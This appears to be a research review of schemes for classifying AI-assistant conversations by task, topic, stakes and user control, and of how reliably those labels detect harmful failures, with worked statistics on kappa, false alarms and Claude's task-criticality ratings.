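Whole-conversation labels also miss failures that continue in a new chat. Shao and colleagues found that users restarted in only 0.8% of conversations with friction, but this figure includes only restarts within the same chat. If someone gives up and opens a new chat, the two chats are treated as separate conversations, and the first may look as if it ended well.

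Some harms, such as growing reliance on the assistant, only show up over weeks or months. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversations. To detect these slower harms, researchers have to follow users over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) follows users this way in WildChat-4.8M. But one bad answer about a court date is easy to miss in a year of someone's history, and long histories are easier to trace to a person. Anthropic's privacy analysis for outside researchers relies on each study using a fresh random sample, and Anthropic says it would have to revisit the analysis if it supported research over time.

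The measured failure rate depends on the unit being counted, whether chats are split by subject, and how researchers draw their sample. For some analyses, Anthropic drew random answers and kept one per conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be selected. If long conversations fail more often, this sampling method raises the measured failure rate per conversation.

### How Shao and colleagues built their facets

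To develop their 17 facets, Shao and colleagues each proposed themes based on earlier research, then grouped them into facets through discussion. For each facet, they labelled ten random WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. The labels matched 56% of the time. They studied the disagreements, rewrote the prompts with sharper definitions, and repeated this until the labels for those same conversations matched 100% of the time.

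The disagreements helped improve the prompts, but the 100% score is very weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers kept revising the prompts until they gave the right answers for those ten conversations. A fair test would use conversations that weren't used to revise the prompts.

Ten conversations would be too few even if they were fresh. A labeller that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of labelling all ten correctly. Rare labels are an even bigger problem, because a label that applies to 5% of conversations has a 60% chance of not appearing in a random ten. The prompt could then work badly for that label and still score 100%.

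In the third stage, Shao and colleagues ran the prompts on 10,000 WildChat conversations to check that the labels weren't nearly all the same. They used normalised entropy:

H_norm = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

Here *K* is the number of categories and *pᵢ* is the share of conversations in category *i*. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. Task criticality, their four-level stakes label, scored 0.75. The check also led them to widen three of their scales from 1–5 to 1–6, because the model kept assigning 3.

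This test can reveal a useless facet, but it can't show that the labels are right. A model that picked labels at random would score close to 1. The test would also give a low score to an accurate label for something rare. If 1% of conversations are harmful and a yes-or-no label identifies them perfectly, its normalised entropy is only 0.08.

A prompt that labels WildChat well may fail on other conversations. Some of the outside groups' questions produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where nobody could read the transcripts to catch the errors. Anthropic's own researchers guard against this by revising their questions many times over several weeks.

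A better test is possible despite the privacy constraints. Tamkin and colleagues read 200 real conversations to check their summaries, so authorised staff could do the same for a new set of facets and publish only the agreement figures. Other studies have tested their labels more thoroughly. For example, *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, used 100 human labels for each task and compared 9 to 11 models, using two to four wordings of each prompt.

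### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The share of labels on which two labellers agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people read 100 conversations and each marks ten as failures. Five of those are the same and five are different, so they disagree on ten conversations and agree on 90. By chance, they would both say "failure" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both say "fine" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so *pₑ* is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This reflects their agreement on failures better than 90% does, because each person marked only half of the failures the other found.

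The table compares kappas from several studies, including *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which looked at how models respond when users disagree with them. The figures for Chatterji and colleagues come from Thoughtful Technologist's review, which notes that they rest on only 149 WildChat conversations.

| What the label describes | Study | Between people | Between model and people |
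|---|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal use | *How People Use ChatGPT* (four countries) | – | 0.82 |
| Signs such as suicidal thoughts | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Outcome of a disputed claim | *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Topic | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.46 | – |
| Whether the task was completed | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |
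| Quality of the interaction | Chatterji and colleagues | 0.13 | – |

These numbers aren't strictly comparable, since kappa depends on the number of categories and how common each one is. Still, the two lowest rows cover how well the conversation went, which matters most for finding failures. People hardly agree on this themselves, so there is no settled answer for a model to match, and a better model may not help much.

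A better question might make the labels more reliable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two people judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task and agreed on 62% of conversations. Most of their disagreements involved conversations without a real task, such as when the user says "Hi" and the assistant asks how it can help. One person counted these as completed and the other didn't. A separate label for "no task" would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

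In the same study, agreement depended heavily on the mix of conversations. The model agreed with one person on 52% of the conversations they checked and with the other on 39%. Hicke and Tomlinson then reweighted the results to match how often the model gave each label across WildChat-4.8M, and estimated agreement of 72% and 81%. Anyone who quotes a single accuracy figure should therefore say which mix it applies to.

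Labels can also be unreliable in one category even when they are reliable overall. In the four-country study, the model's labels for asking, doing and expressing agreed well with people's overall, but people agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels. That category might include conversations where someone shares their feelings.

Agreement among several models doesn't show that their labels are right either, because the models may share a misunderstanding. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), 11 models labelled the questions that students asked a chatbot. The models agreed with one another slightly more than people did (0.53 against 0.47, on a version of kappa for several labellers), but the labels they agreed on differed from those that people chose.

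### Rare harms and false alarms

A labeller can be very accurate and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful failures. The labeller has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the harmful ones, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of the others. In a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1,000) | 950 | 50 |
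| Not harmful (999,000) | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 are real, or about 9%. Counting every alarm as harmful gives a harm rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. Perfect sensitivity would barely raise the share of real alarms, since 1,000 of 10,990 is still about 9%. Higher specificity would help far more, but *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that even if the labeller wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless items, about half of its alarms would be false at this prevalence.

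The same paper found that false alarms usually involve borderline content and rarely involve completely innocent material. A rise in alarms may therefore mean that something is getting worse, even if the count is too high.

Researchers can correct the overall rate if they know how often the labeller errs. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this formula:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

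In the example this gives (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, which is correct. But the formula only works if the false-positive rate is known very precisely. If researchers believed it was 0.9% when it was 1%, they would estimate twice the true rate of harm. If they believed it was 1.1%, they would get a negative number. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-checked harmless conversations, far more than any study here has checked.

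The correction also assumes that the labeller makes mistakes equally often on every kind of conversation, which is probably false. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Uneven errors like these can seriously distort comparisons between slices. If a labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless recipe conversations and 3% of harmless legal ones, legal advice can look almost three times as harmful even if the true rates are the same. Researchers therefore need to check the labels separately in each slice they compare.

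Another approach is to have people read everything the labeller flags. In the study of delusional spirals, two researchers did this for the most sensitive labels. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 flagged for violent thoughts, and used only the confirmed ones. Both rates are much higher than 9%, probably because such messages are far more common in those chats than in ordinary traffic. But reading the flagged messages doesn't reveal what the labeller missed. In the example, a reader would have to go through almost 20,000 unflagged conversations to find one harmful failure.

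Searching where harm is more common reduces the share of flags that are false alarms. If 5% of the conversations in a subset are harmful failures, 83% of the same labeller's flags there are correct. A facet that concentrates harm in a small subset therefore also makes the harm labels more trustworthy, provided that the model can reliably assign conversations to that subset.

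## Classifying by task and topic

Most published figures on how people use AI assistants come from schemes that sort conversations by task (what the user wants done) or by topic (what the conversation is about). These labels help engineers fix faults, but they are less useful for finding harmful failures because the same task can be low-stakes for one user and high-stakes for another.

### Occupational task lists

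Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes more than 900 occupations through about 20,000 tasks, some as specific as "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs". It also groups the tasks into broader categories, including 332 "intermediate work activities" that many occupations share.

A list of 20,000 tasks is too long to choose from in one step, so Handa and colleagues used Clio to arrange the tasks in a tree. Claude picks the branch that best fits the conversation, then the best branch below that, until it reaches a single task. In their data from December 2024 and January 2025, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 37.2% of conversations. The data are almost two years old, and Anthropic had filtered the sample for work-related conversations.

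The task label doesn't show the user's job. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition might come from a dietitian or from someone who wants advice on their own diet. *Working with AI* (2025), Microsoft's study of its Bing Copilot chatbot, also records the activity but has no data on the user's occupation. An economist can study which tasks people bring to AI without this information, but it matters a lot for assessing harm, because the dietitian would probably notice a dangerous answer and the other person might follow it.

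Microsoft's version labels the user's goal and the assistant's action separately, which could help to find harm. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 105,000 conversations with M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's office assistant, and found an average of 1.68 work activities in the user's goals and 3.26 in the assistant's actions. Advising, providing information and helping with paperwork were the activities most skewed towards the assistant's actions. The tenant with the court summons asked only for a letter, but the assistant in effect also gave legal advice when it stated a deadline, which a label for the assistant's action could pick up.

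Counts and colleagues excluded rare activities from these results to avoid counting false detections. They dropped any activity that made up less than 0.05% of the total, and 169 of the 332 remained.

OpenAI applies the same intermediate activities to messages from personal ChatGPT accounts. *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced figures for 165 of these activities across nearly 100 countries. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that decisions account for 21.6% of work requests in the United States, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. The 21.6% could include both choosing a font and deciding whether to dismiss an employee.

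O*NET's tasks also often combine several activities. *Where can AI be used?* notes that it can be hard to tell which part of a task applies in a given situation, and breaks the tasks down into 15,989 single activities. If one task covers both researching the law and preparing documents, a conversation about the spelling in a contract could get the same label as one about the time limit for an appeal.

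### Private life and Google's ATLAS

A list of job tasks such as O*NET has no category that fits someone asking about their own illness, debt or dispute with a landlord. A classifier that must pick an O*NET task anyway will label the person's own problem as a professional's work, and one that labels only work messages will give the conversation no activity label.

Google has done the most to fill this gap. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions from April 2026 with the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the Gemini API, which software developers use. A classifier first separates work from everything else. Models then summarise the interactions, cluster similar summaries, and match each cluster to a standard category. The categories come from O*NET for work and, for everything else, from the American Time Use Survey,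 in which the US government asks people how they spent their day. The survey's categories include household management, personal care, education and travel.

Only 14% of the conversations in the app and search mode were about work, so a scheme limited to jobs would have missed most of them. ATLAS also found that government services and civic obligations appeared almost twenty times as often as expected from the time people spend on them. Legal, financial and educational matters were over-represented too, and a wrong answer on any of these subjects can do harm.

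The factor of twenty could still mean a small share of conversations. If people spend 0.1% of their time on an activity, twenty times that is only 2%. Google took its sample between 6 and 19 April, around the US tax deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that tax questions may have affected their figures for occupations. Those questions may also have raised the figure for government services.

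Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations took place outside nine to five, which is about what one would expect if people asked questions evenly through a sixteen-hour day. Still, many of the people asking at those times couldn't have phoned an office to check the answer.

ATLAS covers more of private life than the other schemes, but it was designed to measure the economy, and its privacy rules make it difficult to reuse for finding harm. Filters remove personal information, including health and financial details, before any model classifies the conversation. The summaries keep only what is needed to assign category labels, and Google doesn't retain them in the final data. It also discards any cluster with fewer than ten users. A researcher therefore couldn't search the data later to find out how many of the people asking about benefits were destitute. The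 categories wouldn't show this either, because they describe how people spend time rather than their circumstances.

### OpenAI's topics and intents

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into 24 categories, which it combines into seven groups: practical guidance, seeking information, writing, technical help, multimedia, self-expression and other. The 24 include computer programming, tutoring or teaching, translation, cooking and recipes, and personal writing or communication.

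A second facet covers what the user wants. In *Asking*, the user wants information or advice. In *Doing*, the user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, such as drafting an email. *Expressing* covers messages with neither aim, such as a remark about how the day went. This facet is independent of topic, so questions about chemotherapy and about football scores are both *Asking*.

OpenAI (2026) describes its Signals project, which publishes the figures, as a way to show workers, teachers and governments who uses AI, where use is growing and what people use it for. The categories suit that purpose well but work poorly for finding failures, which OpenAI didn't design them to do.

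The 2025 study of ChatGPT is still widely quoted, but newer figures are available. In the table, the 2025 topic shares come from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and the 2025 work share comes from OpenAI. The 2026 figure for practical guidance comes from Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), and those for writing and work come from Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). The 2026 figure for seeking information comes from Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), and the one for multimedia comes from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

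| Share of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts | Mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 24% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 24% | About 20% |
| Multimedia | – | 7.8% |
| Related to work | About 30% | 32.2% |

The two columns come from different releases, and the differences between them aren't reliable trends. The apparent fall in information seeking since 2025, from 24% to 20%, is probably a change in measurement, because Southern reports that information seeking has risen, though by less than OpenAI's earlier data showed. The small rise in work may also be a change in measurement, since the newer series shows work falling from 51.6% to 32.2% since July 2024.

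The 2025 baseline for intent is 49% Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. In OpenAI's August 2026 release, Doing is more than twice as common at work as outside it.

These shares vary by product, so none of them describes AI assistants in general. Work makes up 14% of conversations in Google's app and search mode, 32.2% of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts, and between 82% and 89% of use on M365 Copilot Chat. In almost 60% of Copilot prompts, users ask for information or for improvements to existing text, and only about 2% of prompts are for informal conversation or entertainment. A company that used Copilot's figures to decide which failures to look for would be badly prepared for the users of a consumer app.

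### Requests and follow-ups

Other schemes follow the conversation more closely. The Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions, which Shelby and colleagues developed at Google, has three levels. At the top are six modes, which divide into 14 strategies and then into 57 request types:

- **Information seeking** includes direct factual questions and requests for other perspectives.
- **Information processing and synthesis** includes summaries, explanations and comparisons.
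- **Procedural guidance and execution** includes how-to instructions, calculations and checks on whether a plan is feasible.
- **Content creation and transformation** includes writing something new or reworking a text.
- **Social interaction** includes politeness and expressions of emotion.
- **Meta-conversation** covers managing the exchange, for example by giving the assistant a role or telling it that its answer was wrong.

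The labels apply to each user turn, and one turn can have several. This is an advantage over OpenAI's three intents, because a message with both a worry and a request can get a label for each.

To build the scheme, three researchers read 200 conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT without any categories in mind and noted what users were asking for. They read another 200, and one of them then read 499 more. A search of earlier research added requests that were rare in the sample, such as trying to find something whose name the user has forgotten. The first author then labelled 294 new conversations, and all 1,247 user turns fitted the scheme without any new modes or strategies.

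That last test is good evidence that the scheme covers most requests in those two collections, but weaker evidence that the labels are reliable. One of the scheme's creators did the labelling alone, and the researchers never measured how often two people would choose the same label. They acknowledge that some boundaries are subjective, such as the one between asking for an example and asking for creative writing. They also left an automatic classifier for later, and without one the scheme can't be used to measure each category's share of millions of conversations.

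The AI Observatory uses three facets that a model can apply to a whole conversation: nine functions, such as content generation and information analysis; nine topics, such as technology; and four types of follow-up, such as extending or deepening the earlier task. The topics are very broad. "Health & Relationships", for example, would include conversations about both a sprained ankle and a violent partner. In Suh and Chang's matching experiment, collections with the same mix of these labels could still differ a great deal.

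### The tenant under each scheme

This table shows whether each scheme would reveal the tenant's misstated deadline or signs of distress. The labels are guesses from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Likely labels | Legal deadline | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET task | Preparing legal documents | Hidden, but "legal" is a clue | Hidden |
| Microsoft's label for the assistant's action | Preparing documents, advising on legal matters | Hidden, but legal advice is a stronger clue | Hidden |
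| ATLAS | Not work; legal or government services | Hidden, but the category is a clue | Hidden |
| OpenAI's topics | Personal writing or communication | Hidden | Hidden |
| Asking, Doing, Expressing | Doing | Hidden | Hidden |
| Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions | Content creation, sharing background, expressing emotion | Hidden | Partly visible |
| AI Observatory | Content generation, under one of nine broad topics | Hidden, unless the topic is a clue | Hidden |

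No scheme reveals the deadline, because they all describe the activity and none compares the letter with the summons. Schemes with detailed subjects at least group the conversation with other legal ones, so reviewers would have far fewer conversations to check for a second question, such as whether the assistant stated a time limit. OpenAI's topics would group this one with thank-you notes and messages to friends. For this tenant's conversation, a list of occupations designed for labour economists works better than a scheme designed for chatbots, provided nobody has filtered out private conversations first.

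OpenAI labels each message separately, so whether the labels capture the tenant's distress depends partly on how the tenant divided the text into messages. If the tenant wrote about the job and the lack of sleep in a separate message, OpenAI would probably label it Expressing. If the same words came in the message that asked for the letter, the label would be Doing, which wouldn't record the distress. Shelby and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem by allowing several labels per turn, though a label for emotion wouldn't distinguish mild annoyance from despair.

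### What task labels do well

Task labels give different studies a common measure. Handa and colleagues and Iscenko and colleagues both counted how many occupations had AI use in a given share of their tasks:

| Share of an occupation's tasks with AI use | Claude, 2024–25 | Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 36% of occupations | About 30% |
| At least half | 11% | 11% |
| At least three-quarters | 4% | 3% |

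These figures are surprisingly close for two companies with different assistants, users and software. Some of the closeness may be luck, because the companies used different thresholds. Anthropic counted a task if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts, while Google required 25 users but had a much larger sample. Even so, the figures can be compared because both companies used O*NET tasks. Two sets of model-named clusters would have been much harder to match.

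Official categories also allow comparisons with the outside world. Counts and colleagues compared the work people do with Copilot to the work people do in banks, consultancies and factories. They found, for example, that checking the quality or accuracy of data made up a smaller share of Copilot use in banking than expected. A similar comparison could help find harm. If a company knows that millions of people deal with eviction notices each year but finds almost no conversations about them in its logs, it may be missing those conversations because of a filter, a vague category or a threshold that excludes small groups.

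The biggest practical advantage of a task label is that it helps engineers work out how to fix a failure. Suppose a company finds that its assistant often gets dates wrong when it drafts replies to legal documents. An engineer can collect 200 sample documents with known deadlines, ask the assistant to reply to each, and run the same test on every new model. Managers can also use the label to decide which team should do this. A finding that the assistant fails people under strain may be more alarming, but an engineer can't tell from it which test to write.

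Task labels are stable only while the company keeps the same scheme. OpenAI has schemes for 24 topics, three intents and work activities. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used another classifier, with 53 categories of capability, to measure how many different things people try as they get used to ChatGPT. Each scheme may suit its own question, but failure rates calculated with different schemes can't easily be compared.

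### What the broad categories contain

One of OpenAI's 24 categories, "Health, fitness, beauty or self-care", would cover both a question about moisturiser and one about chest pain. The seven groups are broader still, and a group that contains a large share of messages can't have a rate of harm far above the overall rate. Practical guidance, one of the seven, makes up 28.1% of messages, so even if every harmful failure fell under it, its rate of harm would be only 3.6 times the overall rate.

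That limit also affects the labels for harm. In the earlier example of a labeller looking for rare harms, about 9% of the alarms were real. Within practical guidance, that figure could reach at most about 25%, if all the harmful failures were in that group. Some are bound to involve writing or other groups, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

The best evidence of what these categories contain comes from donated chats in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, the four-country study from September 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people. When they first applied OpenAI's categories, practical guidance made up 28.8%, seeking information 22.0% and writing 21.5%, which is close to OpenAI's worldwide figures. On these categories alone, people in the four countries appear to use ChatGPT much as everyone else does.

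They then let the topics emerge from the conversations. As in Clio, an algorithm clustered embeddings, here based on up to the first ten exchanges of each conversation. It formed 500 small clusters, which were then merged into between 36 and 53 topics per country. One model named the topics, a second checked the names and the researchers reviewed them. Some of the largest topics were:

| Country | Topic | Share of conversations |
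|---|---|---|
| India | Health and wellness | 8.0% |
| India | Earning money online | 5.7% |
| Nigeria | Current affairs | 7.0% |
| Brazil | Health and wellness | 9.2% |
| Brazil | Self-reflection and emotional conversations | 5.5% |
| Pakistan | Urdu–English translation | 7.2% |
| Pakistan | Earning money online | 5.9% |

Religious questions were also prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan.

Earning money online is the most useful of the discovered topics for finding harm. OpenAI has no category for it, so its classifier would presumably scatter these conversations across how-to advice, writing and other labels. People who need money quickly are obvious targets for fraud, and a bad answer could cost them savings they can't replace. A company that used only OpenAI's categories could miss a serious problem because it wouldn't see these conversations together.

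Some of the other discoveries are less new than they appear. OpenAI's 24 categories already include one for translation and one for relationships and personal reflection. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella nevertheless list Urdu–English translation and self-reflection among several topics that they say have no counterpart in OpenAI's scheme. For these two subjects, most of the loss of detail happens when OpenAI combines the 24 categories into seven groups. Publishing figures for all 24 would recover some of that detail without any clustering.

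The shares also depend on who took part and on how finely the algorithm divided the topics. The participants came from a website that pays people for small online jobs, which probably explains part of the interest in earning money online. Two thirds were men, and the median age in Pakistan was 24. A country with 36 topics tends to have larger ones than a country with 53, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

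Like the fixed categories, the clusters don't separate serious conversations from trivial ones. "Health and wellness" is more specific than "practical guidance", but it still covers both diets and symptoms. The study also couldn't establish whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate. Because both methods use only the start of a long conversation, someone who spends the first ten exchanges on a CV and then mentions unpaid rent would still count as a job seeker.

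Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also looked at what people disclose while asking for something. One of them read 400 conversations that a model had labelled as Expressing. Nearly all also contained a request, and the request was about the personal details. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. Another, in Nigeria, asked what to do after paying a huge sum to an online seller who then went silent.

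OpenAI's definition of Expressing excludes messages that ask for something, so the Nigerian user's message would count as Asking, as would a question about a capital city. The study avoided this by defining Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections. The share of conversations that fit this definition grew to about a fifth in each country. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 11%, and people agreed with only about a third of the model's Expressing labels, so the true share could be much lower. Although only one person read the 400 conversations, that reading is more convincing than the percentage because it shows how people mix their circumstances with their requests.

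### How much control users keep within a task

Two people can use an assistant for the same task and face different risks because one of them does more of the thinking. Shao and colleagues measured this with a five-level scale of human control. At level 1 the AI acts alone, at level 2 the person contributes very little, at level 3 the two are equal partners, at level 4 the person leads with the AI's help, and at level 5 the person has complete control. Of 244,959 conversations with Claude, 72% were at level 4 and 18.2% were at level 1 or 2.

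Task type makes a large difference to these figures:

| Task | Conversations led by the AI (levels 1 and 2) |
|---|---|
| Creating presentations | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Troubleshooting home electronics and other hardware | 4.2% |

Yet within nearly every category, conversations covered the full range of how much control users kept. Even for presentations, about 41% of users did at least an equal share of the work. Some users who asked for advice on serious matters handed over more control than seemed wise.

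Some of that spread may come from labelling errors, since a model that often misjudges the level will scatter conversations across the scale. Shao and colleagues tested each of their prompts on only ten conversations, so nobody knows how large this effect is. The differences between tasks are much too large to come from such errors. The task label is therefore a fairly good guide to how much control users keep on average, but a much weaker guide to how much any one user keeps.

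The difference affects who can catch an error. The tenant gave the assistant a summons and accepted its letter without changes, which would probably be level 2. Another tenant might write the whole letter, with the correct ten-day deadline, and ask only for better grammar. Both conversations would have the same task label, so a failure rate for "replying to court papers" would average the two. That rate would fall if more people started asking for grammar checks, even if the assistant were no less likely to invent a deadline.

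The AI led only 4.9% of the conversations about personal medical guidance, probably because only the patient can describe the symptoms and decide what to do about them. But directing the conversation doesn't protect the patient, who may have no way of knowing that a dose is wrong.

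## Classifying by stakes

A stakes label records how much damage an error could do. It separates a birthday invitation from a reply to a court summons, which a task label might group together as letters. Shao and colleagues gave each of their 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 a stakes label, which they call task criticality. The label works well for contracts, filings and business documents, but it can miss serious harm that affects only the user.

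### The task-criticality rubric

Claude reads each conversation and rates the task on three dimensions, with a sentence of reasoning for each:

| Dimension | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Fully reversible, such as deleting a draft | Partially reversible, such as retracting an internal memo | Irreversible, such as submitting a legal filing |
| External visibility | Private, such as personal notes | Internal team, such as a report for colleagues | External or public, such as a client proposal |
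| Impact | Minimal, such as a typo in a personal note | Moderate, such as a missed low-priority deadline | High, such as a compliance error or a security vulnerability |

Claude then chooses one of four tiers. It has no formula for combining the ratings, only a definition of each tier:

- Ephemeral tasks are fully reversible, private and of minimal impact, such as exploring ideas.
- Operational tasks have moderate stakes within a team, such as a draft presentation for colleagues.
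- Consequential tasks affect outsiders, are difficult to undo or have a high internal cost, such as a client email that needs careful wording.
- High-stakes tasks are irreversible or have major public, financial or legal impact, such as a contract with legal liability.

A fifth label, "not applicable", is for conversations that have no task with clear stakes, such as casual chat, open-ended exploration and "pure Q&A with no deliverable".

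A task has to be at the lowest level on all three dimensions to count as ephemeral, but an effect on outsiders alone can make it consequential. The consequential tier is therefore very broad, and includes both a budget forecast that could lead to layoffs and an email that might mildly annoy a client.

Shao and colleagues illustrate each tier with a conversation from WildChat. Their high-stakes example is a request for an application to stop a trademark registration, which involves legal rights, deadlines and money. Their consequential example is a school presentation about the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. They give it that label because other people will see the presentation, it could affect the student's marks, and it concerns a sensitive political issue. The last reason is weak, and a labeller can easily confuse the seriousness of a subject with the stakes of a task. The persecution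 is extremely serious, but a poor presentation about it would not harm the Rohingya.

The tenant's conversation would probably be high-stakes. The letter is a legal filing, which is the rubric's example of something irreversible, although a court might reopen a case after a missed deadline. The court and the landlord would both read the letter, and an error could cost the tenant their home. The label would be the same if the assistant had given the correct deadline.

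Suppose instead that the tenant had asked only how long they had to answer the summons, and the assistant had replied "thirty days". The tenant could lose the home in the same way, but Claude could reasonably label the conversation "not applicable" because it contains only a question and an answer, with no letter.

### How much of Claude's use is high-stakes

Shao and colleagues report shares for the four tiers that add up to 100%, and add that 34% of conversations had no actionable task. The four shares therefore have to exclude that 34%. The last column converts them into shares of all conversations:

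| Label | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | 12% | 8% |
| Not applicable | – | 34% |

Another of their results supports this reading. Before asking Claude to describe the high-stakes tasks, they separately asked it whether each conversation involved one. It answered yes for 19,447 conversations, or 7.8% of the total, close to the 7.9% that the conversion gives. If the 12% had applied to all conversations, the count would have been about 30,000.

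The 56% figure for consequential tasks covers only conversations with a task, but summaries of the study have blurred this. Anthropic writes that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, and Stanford HAI's *Humans and AI Engage in Meaningful Collaborations*, an article from the university institute that supported the research, gives 56% as a share of "all collaborations". The share of all conversations is about 37%, which is still a lot of serious work, though much of it may be client emails and reports.

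To compare subjects, Shao and colleagues number the tiers from 0 for ephemeral to 3 for high-stakes and take the average, which they call the Task Criticality Index. Across all conversations with a task, the published shares give:

(0 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.24) + (2 × 0.44) + (3 × 0.12) = 1.48

The index varies considerably between subjects:

| Domain | Task Criticality Index |
|---|---|
| Legal and financial guidance | 2.14 |
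| Business support | 1.75 |
| Career support | 1.70 |
| Software development | 1.37 |
| AI and data tasks | 1.32 |
| Creative content | 1.25 |
| Personal health and lifestyle guidance | 1.19 |
| Academic coursework | 1.06 |

Law and finance clearly rank highest. The small gaps lower down, such as the one between creative content and health, are less reliable because the researchers tested the prompt on few conversations.

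About 24% of legal and financial conversations are high-stakes, twice the overall share. If that figure also excludes conversations without a task, an index of 2.14 implies that roughly 66% to 71% are consequential, the next tier down, which puts at least 90% of the domain in the top two tiers. The stakes rating therefore adds little to knowing that a conversation is legal or financial, except where it separates the top tier from the one below.

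An average is also a poor guide to harm because it treats every step between tiers as equal. A domain where half of the tasks are ephemeral and half are high-stakes has an index of 1.5, and so does a domain where half are operational and half are consequential. But if an error costs $1, $10, $100 or $10,000, from the lowest tier to the highest, the average error costs about $5,000 in the first domain and $55 in the second. The share of high-stakes conversations is more useful for finding serious harm.

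### What users do as the stakes rise

People put more effort into conversations with higher stakes. Average length rises from 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. Requests also become about 21% more specific on the researchers' scale. Users break the work into smaller steps as the stakes rise to the consequential tier, but do so slightly less beyond it.

Shao and colleagues also labelled the main thing each user did with Claude's output. The share who used it unchanged falls from 21% on ephemeral tasks to 13% on high-stakes ones. The share who substantially reworked it rises from 46% on ephemeral tasks to 49% on operational and 60% on consequential ones, then drops to 52% on high-stakes ones. The share who mainly asked for explanations or more detail rises from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% on high-stakes ones.

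Shao and colleagues warn that this drop in reworking may mean people oversee the AI less where oversight matters most, because they try to understand its output instead of changing or criticising it. But in their results, they describe the same increase in requests for explanation as users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, and the data fit both interpretations.

There are several innocent explanations. Someone who doesn't understand a contract should probably ask what it means before rewriting it, and may be wise not to rewrite it at all. The tasks also differ between tiers. Many consequential tasks are emails and reports, which people adapt to their own style, while high-stakes tasks include more legal documents with fixed wording. Each conversation gets only one label for how the user engaged, so a user who asks six questions and then corrects two paragraphs may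 be counted only as wanting to understand. People can also edit a document after they close the chat.

Fewer people now accept high-stakes output unchanged, which is also evidence against the worry that they are giving up on oversight. People still rework output more often on high-stakes tasks than on ephemeral ones.

The extra length is also hard to interpret. Contracts are more complicated than jokes, so they take more turns even if the user is no more careful, and some of those turns may be spent on misunderstandings and corrections. Length could also affect the label, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to mention a court date or a large sum of money, and so gives Claude more reasons to choose a higher tier.

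Even careful users may not catch an error. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. Because the agent's preference was random, the analysts can't have agreed so often just because it was right. The trial didn't study people dealing with their own legal or medical problems, but such people would presumably find it even harder to disagree.

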